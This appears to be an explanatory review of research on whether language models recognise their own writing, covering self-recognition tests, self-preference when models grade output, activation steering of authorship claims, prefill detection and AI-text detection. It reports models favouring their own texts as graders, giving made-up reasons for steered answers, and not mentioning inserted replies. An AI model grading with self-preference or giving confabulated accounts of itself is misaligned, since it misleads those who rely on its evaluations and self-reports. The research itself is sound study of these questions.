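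If models treat human texts in the same way, they will be more inclined to claim a polished student essay as their own than a clumsy one. None of these studies tested that on essays, but the results for human summaries in the study by Panickssery and colleagues fit the idea. All three models were most likely to prefer their own summary when the alternative was written by a human. GPT-4 may therefore have told its summaries from human ones partly by judging their quality.

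### Over-claiming and self-denial

*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports the most pessimistic results. The researchers had ten models, among them GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4, write stories, technical explanations and opinion essays. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words for one collection and 100 texts of about 500 words for another. Neither collection included human texts. Every model then judged every text, one at a time.

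Only a tenth of the texts came from the model being tested, so a program that always answered "no" would have scored 90 percent. The ten models averaged 82.1 percent on the short texts and 72.3 percent on the long ones, and none scored above 90 percent. Bai and colleagues describe this as a consistent failure of self-recognition.

However, a score below 90 percent isn't enough to show that. The table compares three invented models on 1,000 texts, 100 of which are their own.

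| Invented model | Says "yes" to its own texts | Says "yes" to other texts | Accuracy | Likelihood ratio of a "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0% | 0% | 90% | undefined |
| Always "yes" | 100% | 100% | 10% | 1 |
| Partly informed | 60% | 15% | 82.5% | 4 |

The third model is about as accurate as the real models were on short texts, and less accurate than the first, which always answers "no". But a "yes" from the third model is useful evidence, while the first model's answers can never help identify its texts. When most texts in a collection have the same correct answer, accuracy depends mostly on whether a model's bias toward "yes" or "no" happens to match that answer.

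Bai and colleagues also report a better measure, F1, which combines the share of a model's claims that were right with the share of its own texts that it claimed. The partly informed model in the table would score 41 percent, but all ten real models scored below 30. GLM-4.5 claimed nearly half of all the texts, and with an F1 below 30 percent, its "yes" can't have had a likelihood ratio much above 2. The pessimistic conclusion therefore holds up fairly well for models that often said yes, though the F1 scores are a better reason for it than the 90 percent baseline.

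GLM over-claimed, and Gemini 2.5 Flash went further on the long texts, where it was the only model that mostly answered "yes". The lowest accuracy on those texts was 11.4 percent, which a model can get only by claiming almost everything. The longer texts mainly strengthened the models' leanings, although they should have given the models more to go on. Gemini also gave much more detailed reasoning about the long texts, with remarks on vocabulary, structure and tone, so a user might well have found these wrong answers more convincing.

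GPT-5, Grok 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek V3 almost never claimed a text, even one they had written, which Bai and colleagues call self-denial. In one case GPT-5's reasoning was that "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea". That may be a sensible policy for a chatbot, but it makes a denial nearly worthless as evidence that someone else wrote the text. Suppose a model answers "no" for 99 percent of its own texts and 99.5 percent of everyone else's. A "no" then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.005 in favor of another author. A "yes" would be twice as likely for the model's own texts, but it would hardly ever occur. Bai and colleagues mention the possibility that companies train their models to deny authorship so that the models don't appear to be conscious.

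In a second task, the models saw a list of all ten candidates and had to name the one that had written the text. They were right 10 to 11 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. GPT and Claude models made up 94 to 98 percent of their answers but had written only 40 percent of the texts. Only four or five of the ten models ever named themselves. GPT-4.1 named itself every time, so its answer has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. Telling the models in advance that the text came from one of the ten made little difference in either task.

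The models' written reasoning suggests some reasons for their errors. They often put GPT, Claude and Gemini in a top tier and credited them with anything well written. GPT-5 attributed one text to Claude because it considered the phrase "not merely X but Y" typical of Claude. Gemini had written that text, and it used "not merely" more than any other model in the study. GPT-5 also dismissed "gpt-5" as a made-up name because its training data predated its release. But ignorance of their own identity can't explain most of the failures, since nine of the ten models named the right family every time they were asked "Who are you?" The exception, GLM, said it was Claude in half of its replies.

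### Why the studies seem to disagree

Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 could often recognize its own writing, but Bai and colleagues found that ten newer models could not recognize theirs. Both findings can be correct because the tests differed in most important respects.

The studies compared the models' writing with different kinds of text. In the studies by Panickssery and colleagues and by Ackerman and Panickssery, models succeeded most clearly when distinguishing their own writing from human writing. Davidson and colleagues and Bai and colleagues did not include human writers. Rudolf Laine and colleagues also found that some models beat chance when the alternative was a human text, according to a short review in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). Telling one chat model from another is harder, especially after researchers remove easy clues such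 as length.

These percentages can't be compared directly, because the tests also differed in format and scoring. GPT-4's 73.5 percent comes from a paired test, where guessing gives 50 percent. The averages of 82.1 and 72.3 percent come from individual tests, where always answering "no" gives 90 percent. Ackerman and Panickssery's 65.8 percent comes from ranking probabilities, so a model that answered "no" every time could still have scored well.

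The kind of text can even reverse a result. Panickssery and colleagues mention a 2023 experiment with ten-sentence fables in which GPT-4 did worse than chance at recognizing its own writing and GPT-3.5 did better than GPT-4. They found the opposite with news summaries.

To explain the disagreement, St. Amand and colleagues varied these choices within one study. Their 21 models, released in 2024 and 2025, wrote summaries, conversational replies, answers to questions about safety, and computer code. In the individual test, the researchers told each model that half of the texts were its own. They gave equal weight to accuracy on the model's own texts and accuracy on other texts, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 50 percent regardless of the mix.

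They then estimated how well each model would do against a competitor of equal strength. The average was about 60 percent in the paired test and 54 percent in the individual one. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the 21 in the individual test, scored 72 percent in the paired test and 62 percent in the individual one. Two others that did well with pairs lost nearly all of their advantage with a single text. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 75 percent to 51, and one version of Alibaba's Qwen3 fell from 78 percent to 51. Reasoning before answering helped in some cases and hurt in others, and Opus 4.1 did worse with it in both tests.

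If a model errs equally often in both directions, a score of 54 percent in an individual test gives a "yes" a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 (0.54 divided by 0.46), and Opus 4.1's result gives about 1.6. These individual results are more relevant to a lecturer than the higher paired scores, though here too the model had been told that the chances were even.

This small advantage may not come from recognition. Two models with the same Arena rating are equally popular with human voters, but each may still rate its own answers higher. A model that labels the answer it rates higher as its own would then beat chance. St. Amand and colleagues also did not control for the length or correctness of the answers.

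In one version of the test, the researchers presented the texts as the model's own earlier replies in the conversation. When judging a single text written by either itself or an equally strong competitor, every model they analyzed this way scored within five percentage points of chance, including Opus 4.1 at 54 percent.

These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the newest ones may be better at recognizing their own writing. Desai and colleagues got good results from the newest models on naming the source of a text, but that doesn't settle the question, because a model could do that task well and still, out of caution, deny that it wrote its own texts.

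### Training a model to recognize itself

Training can improve self-recognition. Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on pairs of summaries of 500 articles, with the right answer supplied, and report accuracy above 90 percent for both. Their detailed results support this better for GPT-3.5, which scored 0.90 on the one-sentence summaries and 0.96 on the CNN highlights when trained and tested on the same dataset. When tested on the dataset it wasn't trained on, it scored 0.74 and 0.76. No version of Llama 2 trained for self-recognition scored above 0.80 in those results.

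After training, GPT-3.5 was better at telling AI from human writing when given a single text, but hardly better at telling its own writing from GPT-4's. In the individual test on one-sentence summaries, training on 500 articles from the same dataset raised the likelihood ratio of a "yes" against human writers from about 1.4 to about 3.5. Against GPT-4, the ratio rose from 1.0 to about 1.1.

St. Amand and colleagues trained three small models to claim their own texts, using only 100 examples of each kind of task. The models generally improved on formats and kinds of text not used in training, though results were weakest for computer code. The researchers then trained one of the models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, to claim a Qwen model's texts as its own, and this also carried over to new situations. It seems that a model can learn to claim a particular style whether or not the style is its own,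 so a developer could train a model to recognize its own writing or to claim a competitor's.

In *Cognitive Surgery*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried to get three small models to explicitly recognize their own writing without changing the models' weights. In the individual test, the models averaged between 39 and 49 percent without the new method. With it, the averages rose to 83 percent for a Qwen model, 66 for a Llama model and 88 for a DeepSeek model.

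The method works on the long list of numbers, $\mathbf{h}$, that the model computes from the text and the question just before it picks its first word. The researchers first collect these lists for texts that they know the model wrote and for texts that they know it didn't. From each group they extract the 64 directions that best capture how its lists vary, written $V_s$ for the model's own texts and $V_o$ for the others. For a new text, they calculate how strongly its list points along each set of directions:

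$$E_s=\lVert V_s^{\top}\mathbf{h}\rVert,\qquad E_o=\lVert V_o^{\top}\mathbf{h}\rVert$$

If $E_s$ is larger, the researchers count the text as the model's own. They then alter $\mathbf{h}$ strongly enough to make the model give the answer they calculated.

A separate classifier, built from texts of known origin, thus determines whether the model outputs "yes" or "no." The experiment does suggest that a model's internal numbers contain more information about who wrote a text than its ordinary answers do, which *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) also investigates. But the same numbers separated ChatGPT's texts from human ones when Qwen processed them, so they needn't reflect any special familiarity with Qwen's own writing. As in the other studies, results also depended on the alternative, with the Qwen model's accuracy at 99.5 percent against human texts and 66 percent against Llama's. Someone who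 types a question into a chatbot can't apply the method.

### Self-preference

Companies and researchers often use language models to grade other models' output, and a grader may favor its own writing, which is called self-preference. When Panickssery and colleagues asked GPT-4 which of two summaries was better, its average preference for its own was 0.71 on the one-sentence summaries and 0.91 on the CNN highlights, where 0.5 would be neutral. Better writing can't explain all of this, because for some articles two models each preferred their own summary to the other's, and at most one of the two summaries can have been better.

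Panickssery and colleagues suspect that models favor their own texts because they recognize them. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries better or worse, the models' preference for those summaries rose and fell almost linearly with recognition. The researchers also considered the reverse explanation, that training had improved the summaries and so made the models more likely to claim them as their own, but found that models did not generally prefer the summaries written after training.

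The straight-line relationship between self-recognition and self-preference is weaker evidence than it appears, because the training may have taught the models to give the same answer to both questions. As a control, Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 to pick the longer of two CNN summaries, regardless of who wrote them. That model scored 0.17 on recognizing its own CNN summaries and 0.19 on preferring them, which is close to the line, probably because it had learned to choose the longer text whatever the question was. They acknowledge that their experiments don't prove that self-recognition causes self-preference.

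Bai and colleagues argue that recognition can't be the main cause of self-preference if models don't recognize their own texts. They think a liking for familiar styles is a more plausible cause. A model could then favor its own writing for its style, without judging who wrote it.

The training experiments of St. Amand and colleagues offer some support for a link between recognizing a text as one's own and favoring it. They had their trained models rank answers from several models. After learning to recognize its own texts, GPT-OSS 20B moved its own answers up by an average of 0.76 places. After learning to claim Qwen's texts instead, it moved Qwen's answers up by 1.14 places. The effect isn't universal, since the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, ranked its own answers lower after most kinds of training. The experiment also can't fully separate a preference for answers the model identifies as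 its own from a trained habit of choosing a certain style.

Whichever explanation is right, a model is more likely to say it wrote a text if it also rates the text highly. If a chatbot praises an essay and then claims to have written it, the praise adds little or no independent support to the claim.

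## What inside a model produces the claim "I wrote this"

A model that tends to say it wrote the texts it rates highly can be right fairly often, even if its answers don't depend on who wrote the texts. Researchers can find out what an answer does depend on by changing something inside the model while keeping the text the same. If the answer changes, what they changed is one of its causes.

A language model is a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. For every token, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. The model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" come from the last layer. Anyone who has a model's weights can record the activations or overwrite them partway through the computation. Outsiders can't do this to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, so most of the evidence comes from open models that were well behind the best ones in 2026.

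### Surprise and entropy

One possible cause of a claim is how predictable the text is to the model. The surprise of a token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, and entropy is the surprise that the model should expect on average before it sees the token:

$$S=-\ln P(\text{token}),\qquad H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

Suppose again that a model gives "right", "around" and "back" probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 percent after "Instead of turning left, she turned". The surprise is 0.36 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) if the next word is "right" and 2.30 if it is "back". The entropy is 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 1.61 + 0.1 × 2.30, or about 0.80. With probabilities of 98, 1 and 1 percent, the entropy would be only 0.11, because nearly all the probability would be on one word. The perplexity of a whole text is $e$ raised to the average surprise per token.

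A model's own text should usually be more predictable to it than other people's, so it could recognize its writing by low perplexity. Ackerman and Panickssery tested whether the small Llama 3 chat model did this. They found that the signal was present, with the model's version having the lower perplexity in 99 percent of pairs when the model and a human had each continued the same passage, and in 80 percent for the CNN highlights.

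However, the model's claims correlated only weakly with perplexity, never above 0.16. The correlation usually had the wrong sign, so the model was very slightly more likely to claim the less predictable text. In most comparisons, it would have done better by picking the text with lower perplexity.

Perplexity also works much less well without the prompt that produced the text. *LLM Self-Recognition* compared summaries of BBC articles by Llama 3.1 8B with human ones. When the model was given the article and the instructions, its own summaries scored as more predictable than the human ones 99 percent of the time. Without them, this fell to 48 percent, no better than guessing. A summary is easy to predict right after reading the article. A lecturer normally has the student's essay but not the prompt that may have produced it, so would lose most of this signal.

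### A direction that switches claims on and off

Since perplexity explained so little, Ackerman and Panickssery looked for a cause in the model's activations. They took 290 pairs of texts in which the model had correctly claimed its own text and disclaimed the human one. They averaged the activations for the model's texts and for the human texts, then subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction, a fixed list of numbers that researchers can add to or subtract from the model's activations while it runs. Ackerman and Panickssery also removed any part of the direction that merely separated "Yes" from "No" or "I" from "he".

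Adding this direction around layer 16 made the model claim practically every text, and subtracting it made the model deny practically all of them, regardless of who had written them. When the researchers asked who had written a news report about election lawsuits, the unaltered model suggested a journalist. With the direction added, it replied, "I think that I wrote this!" When the researchers subtracted the direction, the model denied writing a passage in which a chatbot introduces itself as a large language model, and explained that the style seemed "more formal and investigative" than its own. That explanation was wrong about the cause of the denial, which was the subtraction.

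This shows that the direction can control the model's claims, but it might not affect them under ordinary conditions. To find out, the researchers removed the direction from the activations. Claims of authorship fell from about 50 percent to under 30, whoever had written the text. The direction therefore contributes to ordinary claims, though it isn't the only cause. Adding it at layer 16 had no effect on an unrelated yes-or-no task, so it isn't a general tendency to agree.

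The texts that activated the direction most strongly were cheerful and conversational, and those at the opposite end were unpleasant or technically complex. Post-training encourages the first kind of writing and discourages the second, so the direction seems to respond to whether a text sounds like a well-behaved assistant. Cheerful text written by a human would presumably activate it too. The direction responded the same way in the base model, but a stronger response correlated with a higher probability of claiming the text only in the chat model, where the correlations were just 0.11 to 0.14.

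The researchers also applied the direction to the tokens of the text being judged but not to the answer, which they call "coloring" the text. Coloring made the model more likely to claim a text it saw alone, and it could change which of two texts the model picked. The direction can thus affect how the model processes a text as well as how it answers.

### Less uncertainty when reading its own text

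Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for signs of recognition without asking models who wrote a text. They had five chat models with 27 to 72 billion parameters answer the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work. Each model then read all the answers while the researchers measured the entropy of its next-token predictions. All five had lower entropy on their own answers than on any other model's. This can't be due to one model writing especially predictable prose, because every model would then have had its lowest entropy on that model's answers.

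The effect depends on a model's size and training. It was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in models with about 70 billion. Llama 3.1 70B showed it only after post-training. OLMo 3 32B, whose developer released copies from several stages of training, showed it once the model had learned to imitate example answers, but only for text in the part of the conversation reserved for the model's replies. After the next stage, in which the model learned to prefer the better of two answers, the effect also appeared for text in the user's message, where a pasted essay would be.

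One way a model's own text could lower its entropy is through low surprise. To test this, the researchers added a single token to a fixed context and compared the entropy before it, $H$, with the entropy after it, $H'$:

$$\frac{H'-H}{H}\approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H}+\beta$$

Entropy rose when a token was more surprising than expected ($S>H$) and fell when it was less surprising. The value of $a$ was similar in a chat, on plain web text and in the base model. In a chat, however, $\beta$ was strongly negative, so entropy fell even when a token was exactly as surprising as expected. Shifting the activations that track surprise moved entropy in the predicted direction, which is evidence that surprise is one of the causes of the change in entropy.

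This is recognition only in the sense that the model's probabilities differ between its own text and other text. A user can't see that difference in a chat window. Models have low entropy on passages they have memorized, such as the Declaration of Independence, as well as on their own writing, so a chatbot whose claims followed entropy alone would claim to have written the Declaration.

### Claiming whatever sounds like the Assistant

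*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) tested which texts Llama 3.1 70B claims to have written. The model read one-sentence news summaries and answered "Me" or "Someone else". It gave "Me" an average probability of 0.85 to 0.88 for its own summaries and close to zero for human ones and for memorized passages. It claimed summaries from its base model and other assistant-like summaries about as readily as its own. Each figure rests on only about 30 summaries.

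In a related test, the averages were 0.85 for 20 summaries by the model and 0.16 for 20 by people. The likelihood ratio for "Me" is therefore roughly 5 when the alternative is a human author, much higher than GPT-4's 2.4 on similar summaries. The ratio is close to 1 when the alternative is other assistant-like text. G. writes that the model can also tell its own text from that of other language models, which is hard to reconcile with this result.

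The model seems to recognize the Assistant, the helpful character that a chat model plays by default after post-training. G. had the model write summaries as 22 other characters, using instructions such as "You are pirate". The model then judged the summaries, both as the Assistant and as each of those characters. The same model wrote every summary in the table.

| Character judging | Character that wrote the summary | Average probability of "Me" |
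|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Librarian | 0.89 |
| Assistant | Pirate | 0.05 |
| Pirate | Dragon | 0.97 |
| Dragon | Pirate | 0.30 |
| Dragon | Poet | 0.96 |
| Poet | Dragon | 0.18 |

If "Did you write this?" means "Did this model generate the text?", the right answer is "yes" in all six rows. But the model's answer depended on the voice of the text and the character the model was playing. So if a student asks a chatbot for an essay in an unusual voice, the same chatbot could deny in a new conversation that it wrote the essay.

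Differences in entropy predicted the Assistant's claims of authorship well. G. subtracted each character's entropy on its own summaries from the Assistant's entropy on those same summaries. The larger this difference, the less often the Assistant claimed to have written the summaries (correlation −0.81). The same kind of comparison failed to predict claims when the judge was a distinctive character such as the pirate. The best predictor of the pirate's claims was how much lower its entropy was than the Assistant's on the same text, whoever had written it.

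G. suggests that the model is carrying out a rough likelihood-ratio test. If the pirate wanted to know whether it or the dragon had written text $x$, it should compare the probabilities that the two would give to $x$. But the prompt never mentions a dragon, so the model has no dragon to compare itself with. The only other character always available to it is the Assistant, so the test becomes

$$\log P_{\text{pirate}}(x)-\log P_{\text{Assistant}}(x)$$

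and a clearly positive result leads to "Me". Suppose the pirate gives a dragon's summary a log-probability of −60, the Assistant gives it −90 and the dragon gives it −40 (the numbers are invented). The pirate beats the Assistant by 30, so it claims the summary, although the dragon would have been a far better explanation. The model has computed a likelihood ratio against the wrong alternative.

Some evidence supports this. G. replaced the Assistant in the comparison with each of the other 22 characters in turn. For seven of the eight most distinctive judges, the Assistant was among the three references that best predicted the judge's claims. A rule fitted without a given judge also predicted that judge's claims moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.47. But these are correlations, and they use entropy as a stand-in for the log-probabilities. G. calls the account speculative and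 didn't find the part of the model that would carry out the test.

The account is also least informative about the Assistant, the case that matters most to users because they normally talk to it. Comparing the Assistant with itself always gives zero. G. tried the other characters and the base model instead, but none worked as a general reference for the Assistant's own claims.

G. also found a direction related to entropy that controlled the claims almost completely. Pushing the activations along it raised the probability of "Me" to 0.99 or lowered it to 0.05, depending on which way they were pushed, for both the model's own summaries and human ones. So entropy-related activations can cause claims in the 70B model, even though perplexity barely predicted them in the 8B one. The push worked mainly on the tokens before the summary. When G. changed only the summary's own tokens, the model never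 claimed human text. Coloring the text had been enough in the smaller model, so the two directions probably have different functions.

### Whether the model meant to say it

In prefilling, a programmer writes the beginning of a model's reply and the model continues from there. A prefilled model may have evidence about who wrote that beginning that it lacks for a pasted essay, because it processed the user's question before the reply began. Chat models often settle on a topic before they start replying. When G. and Lindsey asked for 50 answers to open requests such as "Think of a food", the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B chose the same topic far more consistently than the base version did.

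They then tested whether the chat version could report a prefill. They told it that there was a 50 percent chance that researchers had written the start of its reply, and asked it to answer the question, examine its answer and give a verdict. The main experiment went like this:

1. The user asks the model to think of a food. The researchers start the reply with "Haggis is", and the model completes it. Left alone, the model usually reports that the reply was prefilled.
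2. In a separate run, the user asks for a description of haggis. The researchers save the numbers that the model stores for the tokens of that question, which it draws on when it writes later tokens.
3. Back in the first conversation, the researchers replace the stored numbers for "think of a food" with the saved ones. The visible words of the question and the reply stay the same.
4. The model examines its reply and gives its verdict.

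Before the replacement, the probability of a "prefilled" verdict was between 0.56 and 0.99 in the five topics tested. Afterwards it was below 0.01 in four of them and 0.16 in the fifth. Conversely, swapping in the numbers from the haggis question could make the model wrongly report a prefill when it had freely chosen a food. The researchers produced such false reports in all eight topics they tried, though the swap didn't work at every point in the reply.

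The swap worked even when the researchers made it after the reply was finished, just before the model began to examine it, so the model seems to compare the reply with what it stored earlier only when it has to give a verdict. In one unaltered conversation, the model correctly judged that its reply had been prefilled and explained that the first sentence was "a bit more poetic than my usual tone". But the swap can reverse a verdict without changing a word of the reply, so such remarks about style may have little to do with how the model reached its verdict.

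G. and Lindsey also split the effect of the swap into the part along the directions for surprise and entropy and the rest. The first part alone left the verdict unchanged, and the second reproduced the full effect. The model's stated verdict on a prefill therefore doesn't depend on the same activations as its lower entropy on its own text. The researchers suggest this could also explain why Ackerman and Panickssery found almost no link between perplexity and authorship claims, although G.'s later result with the entropy direction complicates that explanation.

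G. and Lindsey interpret the stored numbers as the model's intention to write about a particular topic. A simpler possibility is that the model checks whether "Haggis is" would be a natural answer to the question it now seems to have received, since the swap replaces everything it stored about the question. It would then be working out what it would have said without using any earlier plan.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but forced the reply to be an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether Claude had meant to say that, it usually called the word an accident. He then reran the conversation, adding the activation pattern for "bread" while Claude was reading the original sentence, before the forced reply. This time Claude tended to say it had meant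 the word and to make up a reason why bread had come to mind.

Adding the pattern for a random other word didn't have this effect, nor did adding the pattern for "bread" after the reply. Claude read the same sentence in every version, so its answer depended partly on its activations from before the reply. Lindsey counts a self-report as introspective only if it is accurate and the internal state causes it by a route other than the model reading its own output. He also requires the model to represent the state as its own before reporting it, but he did not show this directly. He stresses that the ability is "highly unreliable". It was also most sensitive at a different layer from the other kinds of introspection he tested, so a model that passes one such test may fail another.

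A model can therefore use introspection, in Lindsey's sense, to learn something about a reply in the current conversation, but not about an essay someone pastes into a new chat, because the activations from the time of writing are gone.

Newer models can also sometimes tell which replies in a conversation are their own. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models about harmless preferences, such as indie or blockbuster games, and inserted text that argued for the option the model didn't favor. They then asked whether all the earlier replies were the model's own. Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 9 to 35 percent of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never flagged an untouched reply. In that test, "not me" was strong evidence of an insertion, but "me" was weak evidence against one (a likelihood ratio of 1.1 to 1.5), because Claude also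 claimed most of the inserted text as its own.

Opus 4.5 did much better when the researchers gave it more help, noticing up to 95 percent of one kind of insertion. At least some of this ability comes from clues in the text. Claude models more easily noticed insertions in a different style and hidden formatting tags that the test software had left behind by mistake. GPT-5.2 and a Gemini model were more likely to claim programming work as their own if it had succeeded than if it had failed. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned almost all the programming work it saw, including most of its own successful work.

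Models also often returned to their usual preference without reporting an insertion. Across the models, how well they detected insertions barely correlated with how often they returned to that preference (0.08). Unless asked, they almost never mentioned that a reply wasn't theirs. So even if a model says nothing about an inserted reply, or claims to have written it, the insertion may still have affected it.

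### What the activations contain and the answer leaves out

*LLM Self-Recognition* tested how much information a model's activations contain about who wrote a text when the prompt is absent. The researchers averaged Llama 3.1 8B's activations over each BBC summary and trained a simple classifier on summaries whose authors were known. On new summaries, presented without the articles, the classifier scored the model's own text above human text 99 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for perplexity. The researchers compared the model's normally written text only with human text, so the 99 percent result doesn't apply to telling two models apart.

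They also showed that a developer could strengthen the signal on purpose by adding a random direction to the activations while the model writes. This can leave a signature in the text that is recoverable from the activations when the model later reads it. The signature is a kind of watermark, and so a record of provenance. In one test, a trained classifier told two differently marked copies of Llama apart for 99 percent of texts, and for 89 percent after other software had paraphrased them.

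Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters whether a human or an AI had written various German texts. Classifiers trained on the models' activations typically ranked AI text as more likely to be AI-written than human text about 83 percent of the time for short chat messages, 97 percent for newspaper articles and more than 99 percent for textbook summaries. But classifiers that used only word frequencies did as well or better, so much of the information about authorship in the activations is also available from word frequencies.

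The models' own answers barely reflected this information. Most were close to chance, and some were consistently the wrong way round. After post-training, Qwen3 8B gave the AI-written newspaper article the higher score for "AI" only about 24 percent of the time. A general reluctance to say "AI" can't explain this, because it would lower the scores of human and AI texts equally. The result also doesn't fit well with the view of Zhou and colleagues that information about the author gets lost when a model turns its activations into word probabilities, since that loss should bring accuracy down only to chance.

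Laubrock concludes that the models apply the wrong rule to what they represent. When judging the chat messages, most of the post-trained models treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI, but the AI messages in that collection used more verbs and a more varied vocabulary than the human ones. Post-training made the answers less sensitive to the real author in 14 of 18 comparisons with the base models. It had helped in the tests by Ackerman and Panickssery, but those tests were about the model's own text.

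The training data may explain why the models use the wrong rule. Laubrock searched the roughly 940,000 conversations that developers used to train OLMo 2 as an assistant and found none that asked whether a human or an AI wrote a text. The search could have missed unusual wordings, but the result suggests that the model had little opportunity to learn to connect the information in its activations to the right answer.

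To test this, Laubrock trained the base version of OLMo 2 on 20,000 of those conversations plus about 2,000 correctly labeled judgments of news texts. The trained model ranked AI text above human text about 94 percent of the time for newspaper articles from other sources and 84 percent for textbook summaries. The figure for chat messages was 34 percent, clearly worse than guessing. Features that mark AI writing in news can mark human writing in a chat, so a model that learns to judge one kind of text well may be systematically wrong about another.

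The gap between a model's internal information and its answers may persist in newer models. In a pilot test, Laubrock had GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 write short German chat messages and later asked them which messages came from an AI. With several versions of the question, GPT-5.4 labeled at most 7 percent of its own messages as AI, and Opus 4.6 at most 14 percent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could check whether the models' activations had distinguished those messages from the ones written by students.

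## Whether models can tell AI text from human text and name the model

Laubrock's pilot used short chat messages in German, and newer versions have since replaced both models in it. On longer texts, the best models of late 2026 answer "Did an AI write this?" about as well as a trained detector. In 2023, models' answers to that question were nearly worthless, and in one case misleading.

### ChatGPT and GPT-4 as detectors in 2023

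Bhattacharjee and Liu (2023), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, asked ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 whether an AI or a human had written various news articles. The articles came from TuringBench, which contains human articles from CNN and The Washington Post and AI articles from 19 older language models. For most of these models, ChatGPT recognized fewer than half of the articles as AI-written. It mislabeled about 4 percent of the human articles as AI-written.

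GPT-4 labeled 97 to 100 percent of the AI articles as AI-written, but it also gave that label to more than 95 percent of the human articles, so its "AI" verdict had a likelihood ratio of at most 1.05.

GPT-4 probably misjudged TuringBench's human articles because they contain stray characters, likely left over from data collection. It made almost no mistakes on cleaner human articles from The New York Times. An essay copied from a badly converted PDF might cause the same error.

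Bhattacharjee and Liu also had ChatGPT write 2,000 news articles from real headlines, then asked it whether an AI had written each one. It labeled two of them as AI. Human articles from TuringBench were about 40 times as likely to get that label, so on this material the label was evidence against ChatGPT having written the article. GPT-4 correctly labeled around 38 percent of ChatGPT's articles as AI.

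Bhattacharjee and Liu seem too generous in suggesting that ChatGPT, which did well on human articles, could still be useful for confirming that a text is human. ChatGPT also called more than half of its own articles human, so it was less than twice as likely to answer "human" for a human article as for one it had written.

### From GPT-4o to Claude Fable 5.2

The findings had changed by 30 September 2026, when Vals AI, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, published *Has the Bitter Lesson Come for AI Detectors?* (The "bitter lesson" is computer scientist Rich Sutton's term for the tendency of general methods with more computing power to overtake specialized ones.) Vals AI tested detection on private writing samples, which can't have been in a model's training data, under conditions meant to make detection hard. According to Desai and colleagues, the evaluation showed that Claude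 Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra could compete with commercial detectors at recognizing AI prose.

Desai and colleagues then ran a much larger test. They gave 72 models from 13 developers the same instructions and one text at a time, with no web access. They asked each model to list observations with quotations, then reason about which observations count most, and only then give a verdict. The verdict estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, what share of the text's ideas came from an AI and what share of its prose did. A share of 0.5 or more counts as "AI".

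By "ideas" the researchers mean what the writer decided to say, such as the claims, the events and their order. That gives four kinds of text:

- human ideas in human prose
- AI ideas in AI prose
- human ideas in AI prose, which includes human drafts that a model rewrote or polished
- AI ideas in human prose, where a person wrote up a model's plan in their own words

Ten models judged all 36,427 texts, which come from 24 public datasets and include student essays, peer reviews, fiction, news and web pages. All 72 models judged a sample of 860 texts. The table shows the share of sampled texts for which each model correctly identified the source of both the ideas and the prose, with the four kinds of text weighted equally.

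| Model | Released | Both labels right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 27% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 51% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 62% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 75% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 91% |

A program that answered "human" to everything would score 25 percent, so GPT-4o had almost no useful skill at this task. Mistral Large 2, a model from July 2024, scored exactly 25 percent. In May 2026, when the magazine Granta asked Claude about its prize-winning story, the strongest Claude models were scoring in the low 60s. Desai and colleagues conclude that Granta was "just a few months early".

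Fable 5.2 scored 91 percent, and other leading models from the same autumn scored between 73 and 89 percent. Most of the spread comes from 50 texts with AI ideas in human prose, which are a small part of the collection but a quarter of the score. Fable 5.2 recognized the AI ideas in 49 of them and Gemini 4 Argon in 15. On prose alone, Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Argon and the related model Carbon all averaged 93 or 94 percent, so someone who only wants to know who wrote the words has little reason to prefer one of these models to another.

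The models don't seem to have needed special training for this. Across the 61 models with a score on a general index of AI capability, detection accuracy correlates strongly with that score (0.94). Desai and colleagues suspect that exposure to AI text helps. They cite an estimate that 31 percent of the words in quality-filtered web text from August 2026 came from AI, so training data drawn from recent web pages contains a lot of AI prose.

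The detectors might have remembered the test texts, since the datasets are public. To check, the researchers tested the detectors on 200 stories that people published, or models generated, after their training data ended. Accuracy was at most 3.4 percent lower than on the older fiction, so memory can't explain much of the detectors' accuracy.

### How often the best models accuse a human writer

Gemini 4 Carbon falsely flagged one of 9,687 human-written English texts and caught 97 percent of fully AI-written texts, the same share as Pangram. Its catch rate falls to 92 percent if human drafts that a model edited also count as AI. One error is too few to estimate the false-flag rate precisely. The usual 95 percent interval extends to about 0.06 percent, and at that rate a "yes" would have a likelihood ratio of about 1,700 instead of about 9,000. Opus 5.5 and Sol each falsely flagged about ten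 texts from the same set. Desai and colleagues say that errors this rare can't support a ranking.

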